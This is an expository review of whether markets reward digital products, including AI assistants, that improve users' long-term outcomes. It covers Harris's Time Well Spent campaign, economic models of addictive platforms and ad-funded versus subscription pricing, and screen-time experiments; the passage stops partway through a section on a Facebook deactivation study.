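# Do markets reward digital products that improve users' long-term outcomes?

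## What the question asks and where it came from

Companies that make digital products, such as social networks, video sites, messaging apps and AI assistants, compete for people's time and money. Some of what they build leaves users better off months later, and some mostly holds their attention now. People in the industry have argued about which kind the market rewards since at least 2013, when a Google employee's slides on the subject spread through the company. The dispute was first about phones and social media, and it has reopened over AI assistants.

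One AI assistant might fix a user's broken spreadsheet in five minutes, after which the user leaves. Another might make the same fix but keep suggesting related topics, so that the user is still there an hour later. Which one earns more depends on who pays and for what. A company that sells advertising can show more ads in the hour, and a company that charges by use can bill for more. With a flat monthly fee, the longer session uses more computing power and brings in nothing extra, unless long chats make people more likely to renew. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, used part of this reasoning to explain why it keeps ads out of its product. *Claude is a space to think* raises the concern that ads would give the company a reason to maximize time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business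 contracts, so the argument also helps it market its product, and the announcement contains no data on whether short conversations are profitable.

"The market rewards it" can mean that users choose a product, that someone pays for it, or that the company behind it makes a profit and survives. These don't always go together. Tristan Harris, who later became the best-known campaigner on the subject, learned this at Apture, a start-up whose software let readers of a web page look up whatever made them curious. Harris wanted to help people learn, and readers did, but the paying customers were publishers such as *The Economist*. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) told students that publishers bought the software because it promised to keep readers on their sites longer. Apture ended with what Harris called a soft landing at Google.

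### What companies can measure

Four quantities are easy to confuse. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as minutes, clicks, messages or replies. Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase engagement, whether or not users benefit. Retention is whether users come back after days, weeks or months. Momentary satisfaction is how a user feels about the product in the moment, which a company can gauge from a thumbs-up or a rating. A long-term outcome is the product's effect on a user's life over months or years, for example on health, learning, relationships or work.

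Even engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos to increase watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop about how platforms rank content. A company that judged the change by its first weeks of clicks would have dropped it. But higher retention doesn't guarantee that users benefit, since people also return to things they wish they could quit.

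Satisfaction and long-term outcomes can also diverge. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI at work. The specialists' productivity rose early on, but their expertise then gradually eroded. Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google, call it "alignment myopia" when developers train AI models on what users prefer in the moment and pay too little attention to later consequences. Users' ratings immediately reflect comfort and saved effort, but not the loss of a skill.

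Part of the reason is that long-term outcomes are harder to measure than engagement, retention or satisfaction. Software records engagement automatically, the same logs show retention after some time, and users can report satisfaction with one tap. Long-term outcomes mostly happen away from the screen, so a company has to survey users more than once over time and then work out whether the product caused any change. These outcomes are also hard to use for training. A model learns from frequent signals, one for each answer, and it is difficult to break down a year of someone's life into a score for each reply. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimized for well-being, makes this point and adds that usage-based pricing and retention goals push companies toward the quick signals anyway.

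Researchers who do follow users over time get results that are hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tracked people who used companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. People who used them more intensively at the start tended to be heavier users at follow-up, and heavier use at follow-up went with lower well-being. That link was weak (coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03 on three measures of use), and early use had no significant direct association with later well-being. The pattern also doesn't show whether heavier use or lower well-being came first, since lonely people may simply use companions more. A four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues, which *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses as a warning, had the same problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of talking with a chatbot and found that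 the assignments had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers had not randomized how much people used it.

So a company can be quite sincere about long-term outcomes and still steer by the other three.

### Why a choice may not show what someone wants

Users' choices may not show what they want, which weakens the objection that the question matters little because users are adults who choose what is good for them. The objection relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the eating alone whether the guest loves chips and would like more or hopes that somebody will take the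 bowl away.

In their model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos. After each item there is a probability *q* that the user's reflective self still wants more. Otherwise it has had enough and will gain nothing from the rest. If this self made all the decisions, a session would last 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and longer sessions would mean happier users. But each item also has a probability *p* of triggering the user's impulsive self, which goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. A user who has already had enough then sits through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which is one extra item if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. Each takes time that the user would rather have spent elsewhere. A company that sees only the length of sessions cannot tell whether they grew longer because *q* increased or because *p* did.

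The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but it can still make them worse off by misreading their behavior. Engagement isn't always harmful in the model. Some content is like salad, which a host can keep refilling without harming the guests. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones. That is a philosophical choice a skeptic could reject, and someone who gives the impulsive self's wishes equal weight will find less to worry about.

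Present bias is one common source of such conflicts. It means giving the present more weight than one's own earlier plans would give it. For example, someone decides at noon to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven starts another video. A naive user is one who does not foresee their own present bias or habit formation. Such a user taps "See photo" on a notification expecting to lose a few seconds, and loses twenty minutes. Harris's 2013 slides use this example to illustrate bad forecasting. In a TED talk the following year, *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, Harris instead describes knowing that clicking will take twenty minutes and doing it anyway.

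This difference affects demand for commitment devices, which are tools people use to restrict their own future choices, such as screen-time limits. Someone who sees the lapse coming has a reason to want one, but a naive user has no reason to look for one or pay for it. The tool may also be weak. A writer for the software company Doist deals with candy by never bringing it into the house, and asks in *Can Tech Companies Really Un-Distract Us?* what would stop anyone from ignoring a limit on a phone that is always within reach.

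Users may also escape a bad product by multi-homing, which means using several competing services at once. Someone with two AI assistants on their phone can send each question to whichever handles it better, and can easily drop the worse one. That should push companies to make better products, but the pressure is weaker when a product's value depends on who else uses it. Griffith (2016), in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?*, an essay for *Fortune*, conceded that people are free not to use Facebook or Gmail, but observed that it is impractical to give up a messaging service that all one's friends use.

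### Time Well Spent and the organic-food comparison

After about a year at Google, Harris wrote the 2013 slides and sent them to about ten colleagues, half expecting to lose the job over them. By Harris's account, 150 people had the presentation open at once the next morning and 450 later that day, and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, heard about it in three meetings. An executive offered Harris a place to study the subject, and Harris worked at Google for the next three years as a self-titled "design ethicist."

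The deck, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention," survives in a transcript that the psychologist Paul Marsden posted as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Much of it is a list of human weaknesses that designers can exploit, including bad forecasting, the fear of missing something and the pull of unpredictable rewards, which Harris often compares to a slot machine. Near the end, Harris argued that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so no company can stop without giving up growth. He called this an arms race and concluded that niche start-ups were too small to end it, so change had to come from institutions that set standards for millions of people. He thought Google was well placed to do this because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives.

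That gives little reason to leave things to consumers, but a year later, in the TED talk, Harris argued that consumer demand could change technology. Harris said shoppers had judged food mostly on price until the organic movement established a separate category that people valued differently, and that LEED certification had done the same for environmentally sustainable buildings. Technology could have a similar category, with premium shelf space in app stores, and browsers could steer people toward products designed to respect their time. As evidence, Harris pointed out that McDonald's had no salads, and Walmart no organic food, until customers wanted them.

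Such a label needs something to certify, and Harris's candidate came from Couchsurfing, a website that matched travelers with people offering a free couch. Since 2007, Couchsurfing had estimated how many hours guests and hosts spent together, asked both how good the experience had been, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website, which it counted as a loss. This is about as close as any product in Harris's examples comes to measuring benefit. But the method suited Couchsurfing unusually well, because the benefit was a visit with a beginning and an end, and both guest and host could report on it soon afterwards. It is much less clear what the equivalent measure would be for a news feed.

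Harris developed the plan over the next few years. Data & Society's talk notice, *An Ethical Attention Economy*, describes a certification that would measure "Time Well Spent" instead of time spent. In 2016 Harris left Google to work on a nonprofit of that name. Harris told Bosker (2016), for the *Atlantic* profile *The Binge Breaker*, that software needed new ratings and design standards. By January 2017, in an interview with Recode (2017), Harris was presenting the organic model as one in which users could pay to be manipulated less.

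The examples of McDonald's and Walmart support Harris's comparison less than he wanted. Both chains added something for the customers who asked, but McDonald's kept selling burgers. That kind of demand creates a niche, which can be profitable without changing what most people consume. Doist's writer raised a different problem in 2018. Shoppers can read the ingredients on a packet of cookies, but an app has no such list, and hardly anyone knows what a new feature will do to them. The writer thought junk food was a better parallel, because people know that sugar is bad for them and eat it anyway. Timing may also weaken the comparison, since a shopper picks organic carrots in the store, well before eating them, whereas a phone offers the choice at the moment of temptation. Facebook's users also differed from shoppers because they were not the company's paying customers.

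Harris seems to have come to share some of these doubts. At Stanford in November 2017, Harris still said that products people pay for, such as the scheduling tool Calendly, serve their users' interests. But a student asked how anyone could persuade Snapchat to drop its streaks, the counters that reward friends for messaging every day, when its rivals would keep their own tricks. Harris answered that nobody could, because a company that depends on attention will not give it up when asked. People would instead have to put pressure on the makers of phones and operating systems, or on governments. In an interview with PBS that year, Harris said Facebook was probably YouTube's biggest competitor. If such different products compete for the same hours, more competition could make matters worse.

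The slogan caught on in 2018. In January Mark Zuckerberg took up "time well spent" as a goal for Facebook, and within months Apple, Google and Facebook had all announced tools for tracking screen time. The Center for Humane Technology, the successor to Harris's nonprofit, launched that February with a campaign on children and digital addiction. The announcement, Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), promised standards of ethical design and an "aggressive policy agenda" for regulation. In August, Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* argued that a social movement had become a marketing strategy, and that companies were getting credit for cosmetic changes while advertising still paid them to maximize time. The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2019) billed an interview with Harris as covering how the tech industry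 had "co-opted" the movement. The charge is fair as a description of the companies' motives, but it doesn't settle whether the new tools helped users.

Harris told Lerman of the Associated Press in 2019 that the companies would not change voluntarily. Harris still saw a role for markets, and thought people might pay $8 a month for a Facebook with no interest in manipulating them. By then the Center for Humane Technology aimed to use policy to make the advertising model more expensive and the alternatives cheaper. The Center has since gone further, and its *Reclaiming Our Humanity Today*, the product of an expert panel that met in April 2026, calls for measures that don't depend on consumer demand, including a ban on dangerous and deceptive humanlike designs in AI and a legal duty of care for the companies.

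Others have adopted the label. TechCrunch's November 2025 article *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* reported that the group Building Humane Technology was developing a certification for AI systems, so that consumers could choose a humane chatbot much as they choose a product certified free of toxic chemicals.

### Two hypotheses

One view is that competition alone leads markets to reward digital products that improve users' long-term outcomes. In this view, enough users can tell, at least after a while, which products leave them better off, and they switch to those products or pay for them. The companies that make them earn enough to last, and rivals copy what works. Every one of these steps has to happen, including for AI assistants whose effects may take years to appear.

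The other view is that without rules, competition fails to reward products that help users in the long term. Users respond to how a product feels now, many do not foresee the habit they are forming, and a company that declines to exploit this loses its users' time to rivals that do. On this view, better information or a few principled companies will not be enough, and only a rule that binds all competitors at once can stop companies from competing this way.

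The two views predict different things. If competition is enough, some companies should have reduced engagement for their users' sake without losing users or revenue, and they should be large enough for others to imitate. If it isn't, such products should stay small, and big companies should retreat from well-being measures once these start to reduce usage. The evidence could also be mixed, with a minority paying for products that serve them well and everyone else still using products that don't.

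## What economic theory predicts about competition and payment

The standard argument for competition is that users leave bad products for better ones. It does not require companies to care about their users, but it does require four conditions. Users must know, when they choose a product or soon afterwards, what it will do for them. They must be able to leave easily. Their judgment must determine how long they use the product as well as whether they sign up. And the company's income must depend on how much users value the product, which hours of use may not reflect. Economists have built models that relax some of these conditions and keep others, so they can identify which failures cause harm.

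### Rivals that compete for the same hours

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, assume that users know exactly what they are joining, but that platforms earn money from users' time, as ad-funded services do. Each platform first chooses how addictive to be, a level written *d*. The user sees these levels, decides which platforms to join, and then divides their time. Spending time *a* on a platform gives the user utility *u*(*a*, *d*), and a higher *d* has two effects:

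- *u*(*a*, *d*) falls, so joining is worth less for any given amount of time.
- ∂*u*/∂*a* rises, so each further minute adds more once the user has joined.

A worse service can make the next minute of use more valuable when use is habit-forming. If past use raises the amount of use a person needs before they enjoy themselves, they get less from the same hour and have more to gain from another.

The user also suffers a loss *C*, such as lost work or sleep, that grows with total time spent, and has at most *A* hours available. They would choose to spend *a*₀ hours on a single platform with no addictive features. If *A* is below *a*₀, a monopolist already gets every available hour, so it has no reason to make its service worse and sets *d* to zero. If *A* is above *a*₀, the monopolist raises *d* until the user either spends all *A* hours on the platform or would refuse to join if *d* were any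 higher.

But when a second platform competes, *d* is always positive, because if both platforms set it to zero, either one can raise its own level slightly, keep the user, and take some of their time from the other. *d* stops rising when the user would be equally happy to drop one platform. With two platforms and a user who fills all their hours either way, this happens when 2*u*(*A*/2, *d*) = *u*(*A*, *d*).

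Competition therefore makes the user worse off when *A* is below *a*₀. Above a second, higher threshold, the user does at least as well with two platforms as with one, because a monopolist would take all the benefit. Between the thresholds, whether competition hurts the user depends on the details. Ichihashi and Kim plot an example with *u* = 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*) and *C* = 0.5*a*, for which *a*₀ is about 0.69. When *A* is 0.6, a monopolist sets *d* to zero and the user's net utility is 0.15. Two platforms set *d* at about 0.07, and the user's net utility falls to 0.11 even though there are two services. When *A* is 1, a monopolist sets *d* at about 0.31 and the user's net utility is zero, while two platforms set *d* at about 0.16 and the user's net utility is 0.07.

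This is close to the arms race in Harris's slides, but it happens only when people's time is already nearly full. Adding more platforms has much the same effect as reducing the time available. Multi-homing, where users join several services, also looks less helpful here than it did at first. If each user could join only one service, platforms would compete to be that service and *d* would fall to zero, but when users can join several, a platform only has to be worth adding to the others.

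The companies may not benefit either. When addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competing platforms add more of them than they would if they acted together, regardless of how much time users have. The hours that platforms take from each other largely cancel out, but each platform still pays for the features. In that case, every platform would earn more if all of them had to limit these features.

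Capping the user's total time at *a*₀ removes a monopolist's reason to make its service addictive and gives the user the best possible outcome. With rivals, no cap on total time brings *d* to zero, because the companies still compete over how the user divides the permitted hours. A cap can still lower *d* and help users who had time to spare, and a suitable limit on each service separately would bring *d* to zero. But in this model no individual has a reason to adopt a cap alone, because one person's limit doesn't change how companies design their products.

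These results depend on the assumption that features that prolong use make the service worse. Ichihashi and Kim also solve a version in which the same features raise both the value of joining and the value of each additional minute. In that version, competition improves quality regardless of the time limit. Endless scrolling may fit the main model, while a better search function fits the alternative. The model also has a single representative user, so it leaves out the pressure to stay on a service because one's friends use it.

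### What a price changes

Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms all set *d* to zero if they charge a fixed fee and earn nothing from users' time, because a better service supports a higher fee. Each platform charges a fee equal to what it adds to the user's total utility. A monopolist provides all of that utility, so the user gets a better product but keeps none of the gain.

Free service can even leave users better off than paid service when there are at least two platforms, total time is limited, and spending it has no cost (*C* = 0). A user can drop one platform and spend those hours on the other. That option is worth more when the other platform is addictive, so each has to offer a better deal to keep the user. In the same example with *A* = 1 and *C* = 0, free platforms choose an addictiveness *d* of about 0.17, and the user's payoff is 0.56. Paid platforms choose *d* = 0 and charge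 about 0.15 each, and the user's payoff is 0.48. With neither a fee nor any addictiveness, the payoff would be 0.79.

I would not lean on this result to defend addictive products, because setting *C* to zero makes lost sleep and work free.

 It does show that "users pay" and "users gain" are separate claims.

### Users who misread advertising

Ichihashi and Kim's user makes no mistakes. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, drop that assumption. In their model a platform mixes entertainment with ads for another firm's product, which suits some users and not others. An ad leaves each viewer with a good or bad impression, and it sometimes impresses people whom the product doesn't suit. Sophisticated users know how often this happens. Naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realize how closely the ad was targeted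 at them. (Naive here means misreading ads, which is different from misjudging one's own future behavior.)

In one of their examples, a product suits half of all users, and its ad makes a good impression on 70% of those it suits and 30% of the rest. A sophisticated user puts the chance that the product suits them at 70% after a good impression and 30% after a bad one. These average 50%, so ads don't change how much such users buy overall. A naive user, who takes a good impression as proof, puts the chance at 100% after a good impression and 23% after a bad one. These average about 62%, so showing ads to naive users raises demand. The firm then raises its price, and the platform collects the extra profit through its advertising fees.

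If the platform must choose between ads and a subscription, it picks the subscription when misleading impressions are rare. When they are common enough, it picks ads and shows so many that sophisticated users stay away. Both groups then end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Naive users buy too much at too high a price, and sophisticated users pay the higher price without getting the entertainment. The subscription avoids this harm but leaves users no better off than they would be without the platform, because the monopolist charges a fee equal to the full value of the entertainment.

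When a platform offers both plans, people who dislike ads can pay to avoid them. But the risk of losing those people was one reason the platform limited its advertising. Once it can sell them an ad-free plan, it can show naive users heavy advertising without losing the others. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the platform then turns to ads at lower rates of misleading impressions than before.

Competition does not solve the problem in this model. Two firms with identical products would normally cut prices down to cost, but ads lead some people to prefer one product and some the other, so both firms can charge more. Competing platforms cut subscription fees to zero and show naive users fewer ads than a monopolist would, but still too many if ads for suitable products are persuasive enough. A platform has trouble winning naive users by cutting ads further, because those users overestimate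 how useful the ads are. Both naive users and those who read ads correctly do worse than they would under the same competition if everyone read ads correctly. Where platforms can choose how misleading the ads are, competition does not stop them from choosing the most misleading kind.

Each user in this model joins only one platform, a condition that eliminated addictiveness in Ichihashi and Kim's model. So mistaken beliefs can keep competition from protecting users even when platforms aren't competing for shares of each user's time. The harm shrinks if naive users learn from disappointing purchases, though new naive users keep arriving. The model also treats time spent on a platform as fixed, so it explains harm from what people buy but not from how long they stay. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it a poorer fit for search, where people mostly care about getting an answer.

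*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, question by question, whether to put ads in its AI-generated answers. An ad brings in money now, but repeated ads make the user more likely to leave for good. Ad-free answers bring in nothing at first, but they build up the good experience that leads people to subscribe. The company should show an ad only when the immediate revenue exceeds the expected loss of later revenue, and it should show fewer ads when users have better alternatives. In simulations, companies that relied heavily on ads earned more at first and then lost users, and switching to ad-free answers later did not recover what they had lost.

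The hopeful result follows largely from how users behave in the model, where ads drive them away and good experiences make them more likely to pay. The model doesn't distinguish an answer that helps someone over the following year from one that is merely pleasant. It also includes competitors only as an alternative that the user might choose, whereas the platforms in Ichihashi and Kim's model respond to each other. The model gives a reason to expect fewer ads in AI assistants, but it is less informative about whether those assistants will improve long-term outcomes.

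### Buyers who misjudge their own self-control

A company that sells subscriptions doesn't earn more directly when customers spend extra hours on its product, but its income still depends on what buyers expect when they sign up. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) study what companies sell to people who have present bias and only partly foresee it. They distinguish investment goods, such as health club memberships, which take effort now and bring benefits later, from leisure goods, such as credit card spending, which are pleasant now but have drawbacks later.

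People who overestimate how often they will exercise find a flat gym fee with cheap visits attractive. The club can then collect a year's fees while providing fewer visits than members expected. For leisure goods, the profitable contract instead has attractive terms at the start and high charges for later use, because buyers underestimate how much they will use the product. A flat gym fee can exploit members who overestimate their attendance, but it can also help people who know they tend to skip exercise, who may choose it because free visits make it easier to go.

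Automatic renewal adds to the problem. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that health club members overestimated their future attendance and put off cancelling when contracts renewed automatically. A company that looked only at renewals would count such people as satisfied customers. A company selling an AI tutor by the month could likewise earn revenue from students who mean to study but don't.

Sellers of habit-forming products can also exploit buyers who don't foresee how use will change their tastes. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) compares these buyers with buyers who do foresee the change. Those who foresee it get a fixed fee plus a price for each unit. The others get a "bargain then rip-off" contract, which also has a fixed fee but prices the first units below cost and later ones above it. Payment gives a company a reason to serve users well only to the extent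 that users can predict how they will use the product. Experiments are needed to measure how many people can predict this.

### Companies that misread their users

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues also shows how badly even a well-meaning company can misread long sessions. Suppose each item is worth 3 to a user who still wants more, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. After each item, the user has a 50% chance of having had enough. Without impulsive use, the user sees two items on average, for a net gain of 4.

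Now suppose the platform makes its content harder to stop watching without making it any better. When the chance of an impulsive "one more" reaches 50%, the average session grows to three items and the user's gain falls to 3. At 80%, the session is six items long and the gain is zero. Beyond that point, a user who foresees a net loss stops visiting altogether, so the company would see its engagement figures improve at every step until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. If only the pull of the content changes, the version that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero gain.

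Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. They may spend longer on content because it takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it is about equally valuable. A company could check whether these conditions hold by surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

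A service that neglects some users' tastes to maximize engagement may lose little by correcting this. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a service that recommends two items at a time. Popular items suit everyone fairly well, while niche items delight a few people and disappoint the rest. If people who love niche items are rare enough, the service maximizes engagement by never showing them any, because choosing a tolerable item counts the same as choosing a favorite. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and drops the niche item for users who don't seem to like it.

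For a company that cares only about the present, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' utility by 29.3%. For a company that values the next period at 99% of the current one, it lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. These figures come from a model with chosen parameter values, so they don't estimate the gain on any real service. They show that a patient company may lose very little engagement by serving users better, but may miss the chance if it selects every change by its effect on engagement.

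### One product, two designs

In an invented example, a company can build its product in either of two ways. Design H is worth $12 a month to users and takes 10 hours of their time. Design E is worth $8 a month but seems worth $13 at sign-up, and it takes 20 hours. Informed users know the true values, while naive users believe E is worth $13. Ads bring in $0.30 per hour of use, and the cost of serving users is set to zero for now.

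| Situation | Monthly revenue from H | Monthly revenue from E | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with ads | $3.00 | $6.00 | E |
| Subscription seller, informed buyers | $12.00 | $8.00 | H |
| Subscription seller, naive buyers | $12.00 | $13.00 | E |
| Ad-funded rivals, informed users pick one | $3.00 | $0 | H |
| Ad-funded rivals, naive users pick one | $0 | $6.00 | E |
| Ad-funded rivals, users divide 20 hours | $1.50 | $4.50 | E |

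A monopolist funded by ads can choose E because even informed users prefer $8 of value to nothing. If buyers are informed, a subscription gives the monopolist a reason to choose the better design, although by charging $12 it keeps the whole benefit of that design. A naive buyer pays $13 a month for E, which is worth only $8, and so loses $5 a month.

Suppose the buyer eventually learns the truth and will then pay only $8. Over a year, E earns more than H only if the buyer stays mistaken for at least ten of the twelve months. Quick learning therefore protects subscribers, and automatic renewal weakens that protection. If each hour of use costs the company more than $0.10, H becomes the more profitable subscription even with naive buyers, because people use E for twice as many hours. This may matter for AI assistants, where every answer takes computing power.

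In the last row, the user has 20 hours and spends 5 on H and 15 on E. If both rivals offered H, each would get 10 hours and earn $3. Either could then switch to E and earn $4.50, leaving the other with $1.50. The other would do better by switching too, and they would then split the time evenly and earn $3 each again, minus any extra cost of developing E. If value builds up evenly over the hours, the user's total value falls from $24 with two H designs to $12 with one of each, and to $8 with two E designs.

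### What to look for in the evidence

The models disagree about whether competition helps, but they lead to predictions that evidence can test:

- Where people can quickly judge a product and mostly use one at a time, companies that give up some engagement to serve users better should keep their users.
- Where people already divide nearly all their free time among ad-funded services, a new rival should lead to more addictive design. Companies in such a market may welcome a limit that applies to all of them.
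- Subscription products should have fewer features that prolong use than ad-funded ones. They should also earn a good deal from people who overestimate how much they will benefit or are slow to cancel.
- When a service introduces an ad-free plan, the ad load on its free plan should rise, especially if many of the remaining users misread ads.
- Tests that last for months or years should favor lighter ad loads and more varied recommendations than tests that last for days.
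- Telling buyers how a product affects people later should shift demand toward the better one. If people believe the information and still choose the worse product, mistaken beliefs are not the main obstacle.

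## Experiments on what users choose, regret and will pay for

In several of the models above, competition protects users only if they can foresee how they will use a product and will pay or switch to get a better one. Economists have tested this by paying people to use their phones less, by letting them set limits on their own screen time, and by asking how much they would charge to leave a social network for a month. Someone who says in a survey that they spend too long on Instagram may want a better Instagram, a limit on their use of the current one, or nothing that costs money. Most of the experiments offered people a way to limit their use or quit, so even strong results are only indirect evidence of demand for a better product.

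### Paying people to cut back

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults with Android phones in spring 2020, using Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. About 26,000 people clicked on an ad, and 5,320 installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The analysis covers the 1,933 who stayed to the end. On average they spent 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which many people find tempting.

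At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and 34% had no interest at all in time limits. Those who thought they used their phones too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over about three weeks, up to $150. That is $2.50 for each hour given up. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so people evidently valued a good part of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the following three weeks. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, which economists call habit formation.

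Participants learned about the payment three weeks before it started. Anyone who took the habit into account would have begun cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. In the researchers' model, such a person cuts back by about 16 minutes a day, but participants cut back by only about 2 minutes a day in the last ten days before the payments began. Yet they predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit but didn't act on it. This is evidence against the hope that better information will be enough, because these people already had the relevant information.

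### Limits that people set for themselves

Separately from the payments, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a way to set a daily time limit on each app. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some participants could get more time immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not get any. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, but at some point 89% set one tighter than their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone.

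After three weeks with the limits, participants chose between keeping them for another three weeks and taking various sums of money instead. On average, they gave up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% gave up some money, and 20% gave up more than $10.

That average comes to about $6 a month, which looks like a plausible subscription price. But participants were turning down money from an experiment, which is easier than paying out of their own pockets, and the researchers carried out the choices of only about one participant in 500. Participants had also answered survey questions that guided them to set limits matching their ideal use, and the researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. The researchers had excluded people who already used another app to limit their phone use, but these made up only 5% of the sample, so nearly everyone who set limits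 had not been using such an app before. The researchers see this as unmet demand, and they may be right, but a seller would have to find these people and persuade them to set limits without the surveys.

The tool removed about 7.7 hours of use over three weeks, so a platform that sold such limits itself and collected the full $4.20 would make money overall if it earned less than about 55 cents from each lost hour. It would collect less than that, because at any single price some people wouldn't buy and others would have paid more. The lost hours were also spread over apps that belong to several companies, so a single company limiting only its own apps would lose less revenue, but it would also have less to sell.

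Allcott and colleagues also rewarded participants for accurately forecasting their own use. People with neither the payments nor the limits underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. That error is small compared with those that make "bargain then rip-off" contracts profitable in theory. However, each survey had just reminded participants how much they had used the apps over the previous three weeks, which rarely happens when people sign up for a subscription.

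### Where the 31 percent comes from

The best-known result of *Digital Addiction* is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Nobody observed this figure directly. It comes from a model in which use in each period, *x*, adds to a stock of habit, *s*, and part of that stock carries over:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

A larger stock makes further use more attractive. The model also includes temptation, *γ*, which is the extra value per hour that people put on using an app in the moment but not when they plan ahead. The researchers reach their estimate in four steps:

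1. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. At that rate, it takes about $2.68 an hour to reduce use by a full hour a day.
2. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of about $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so the researchers set *γ* at $1.09. This assumes that the limits removed all temptation.
3. The effect of the payments faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. This implies that *ρ* is about 0.30, and that each minute of habit stock adds about 1.15 minutes of use.
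4. When daily use is steady, the habit stock is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), or about 0.43, times that use. Each minute of use then leads to about 0.49 minutes more through habit. Without temptation, use would therefore fall by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

The limits themselves account for only about half of the 31%, and the rest depends on habit working as the model assumes. If habit amplified the effect of the limits, that effect should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The estimate may also be too low, because many participants could override their limits, so some temptation probably remained, and because most of the researchers' alternative assumptions give larger effects.

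Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to their experiment in a June policy brief, *Digital addiction*. They still attribute about a third of use to self-control problems, but put more weight on how much people differ. They estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that redesigned its app for the average user would therefore be fixing a problem many of its users hardly have. They also acknowledge that the data predate the spread of short videos across social media and include nobody under 18.

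Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants gave up for the limits. The loss comes to about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from it.

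According to the brief, some features make people use an app for longer because they enjoy it, and these people would happily allow themselves more time in advance. Other features make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds increase time spent, and a company can't use limits on the whole app to identify which features to remove. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to distinguish the two.

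### A month without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook altogether for four weeks around the US midterm elections of November 2018. The researchers recruited 2,743 users through Facebook ads and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept. A computer had already drawn an offer for each person. Anyone whose offer was higher than the price they named had to leave and received the full offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Among the 61% who had asked for less than $102, the researchers compared those who happened to get an offer of $102 with those whose offer was zero.

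Leaving Facebook freed about 60 minutes a day, or 27 hours over the period. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time online in general. They did not spend the freed time on other social media. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized.

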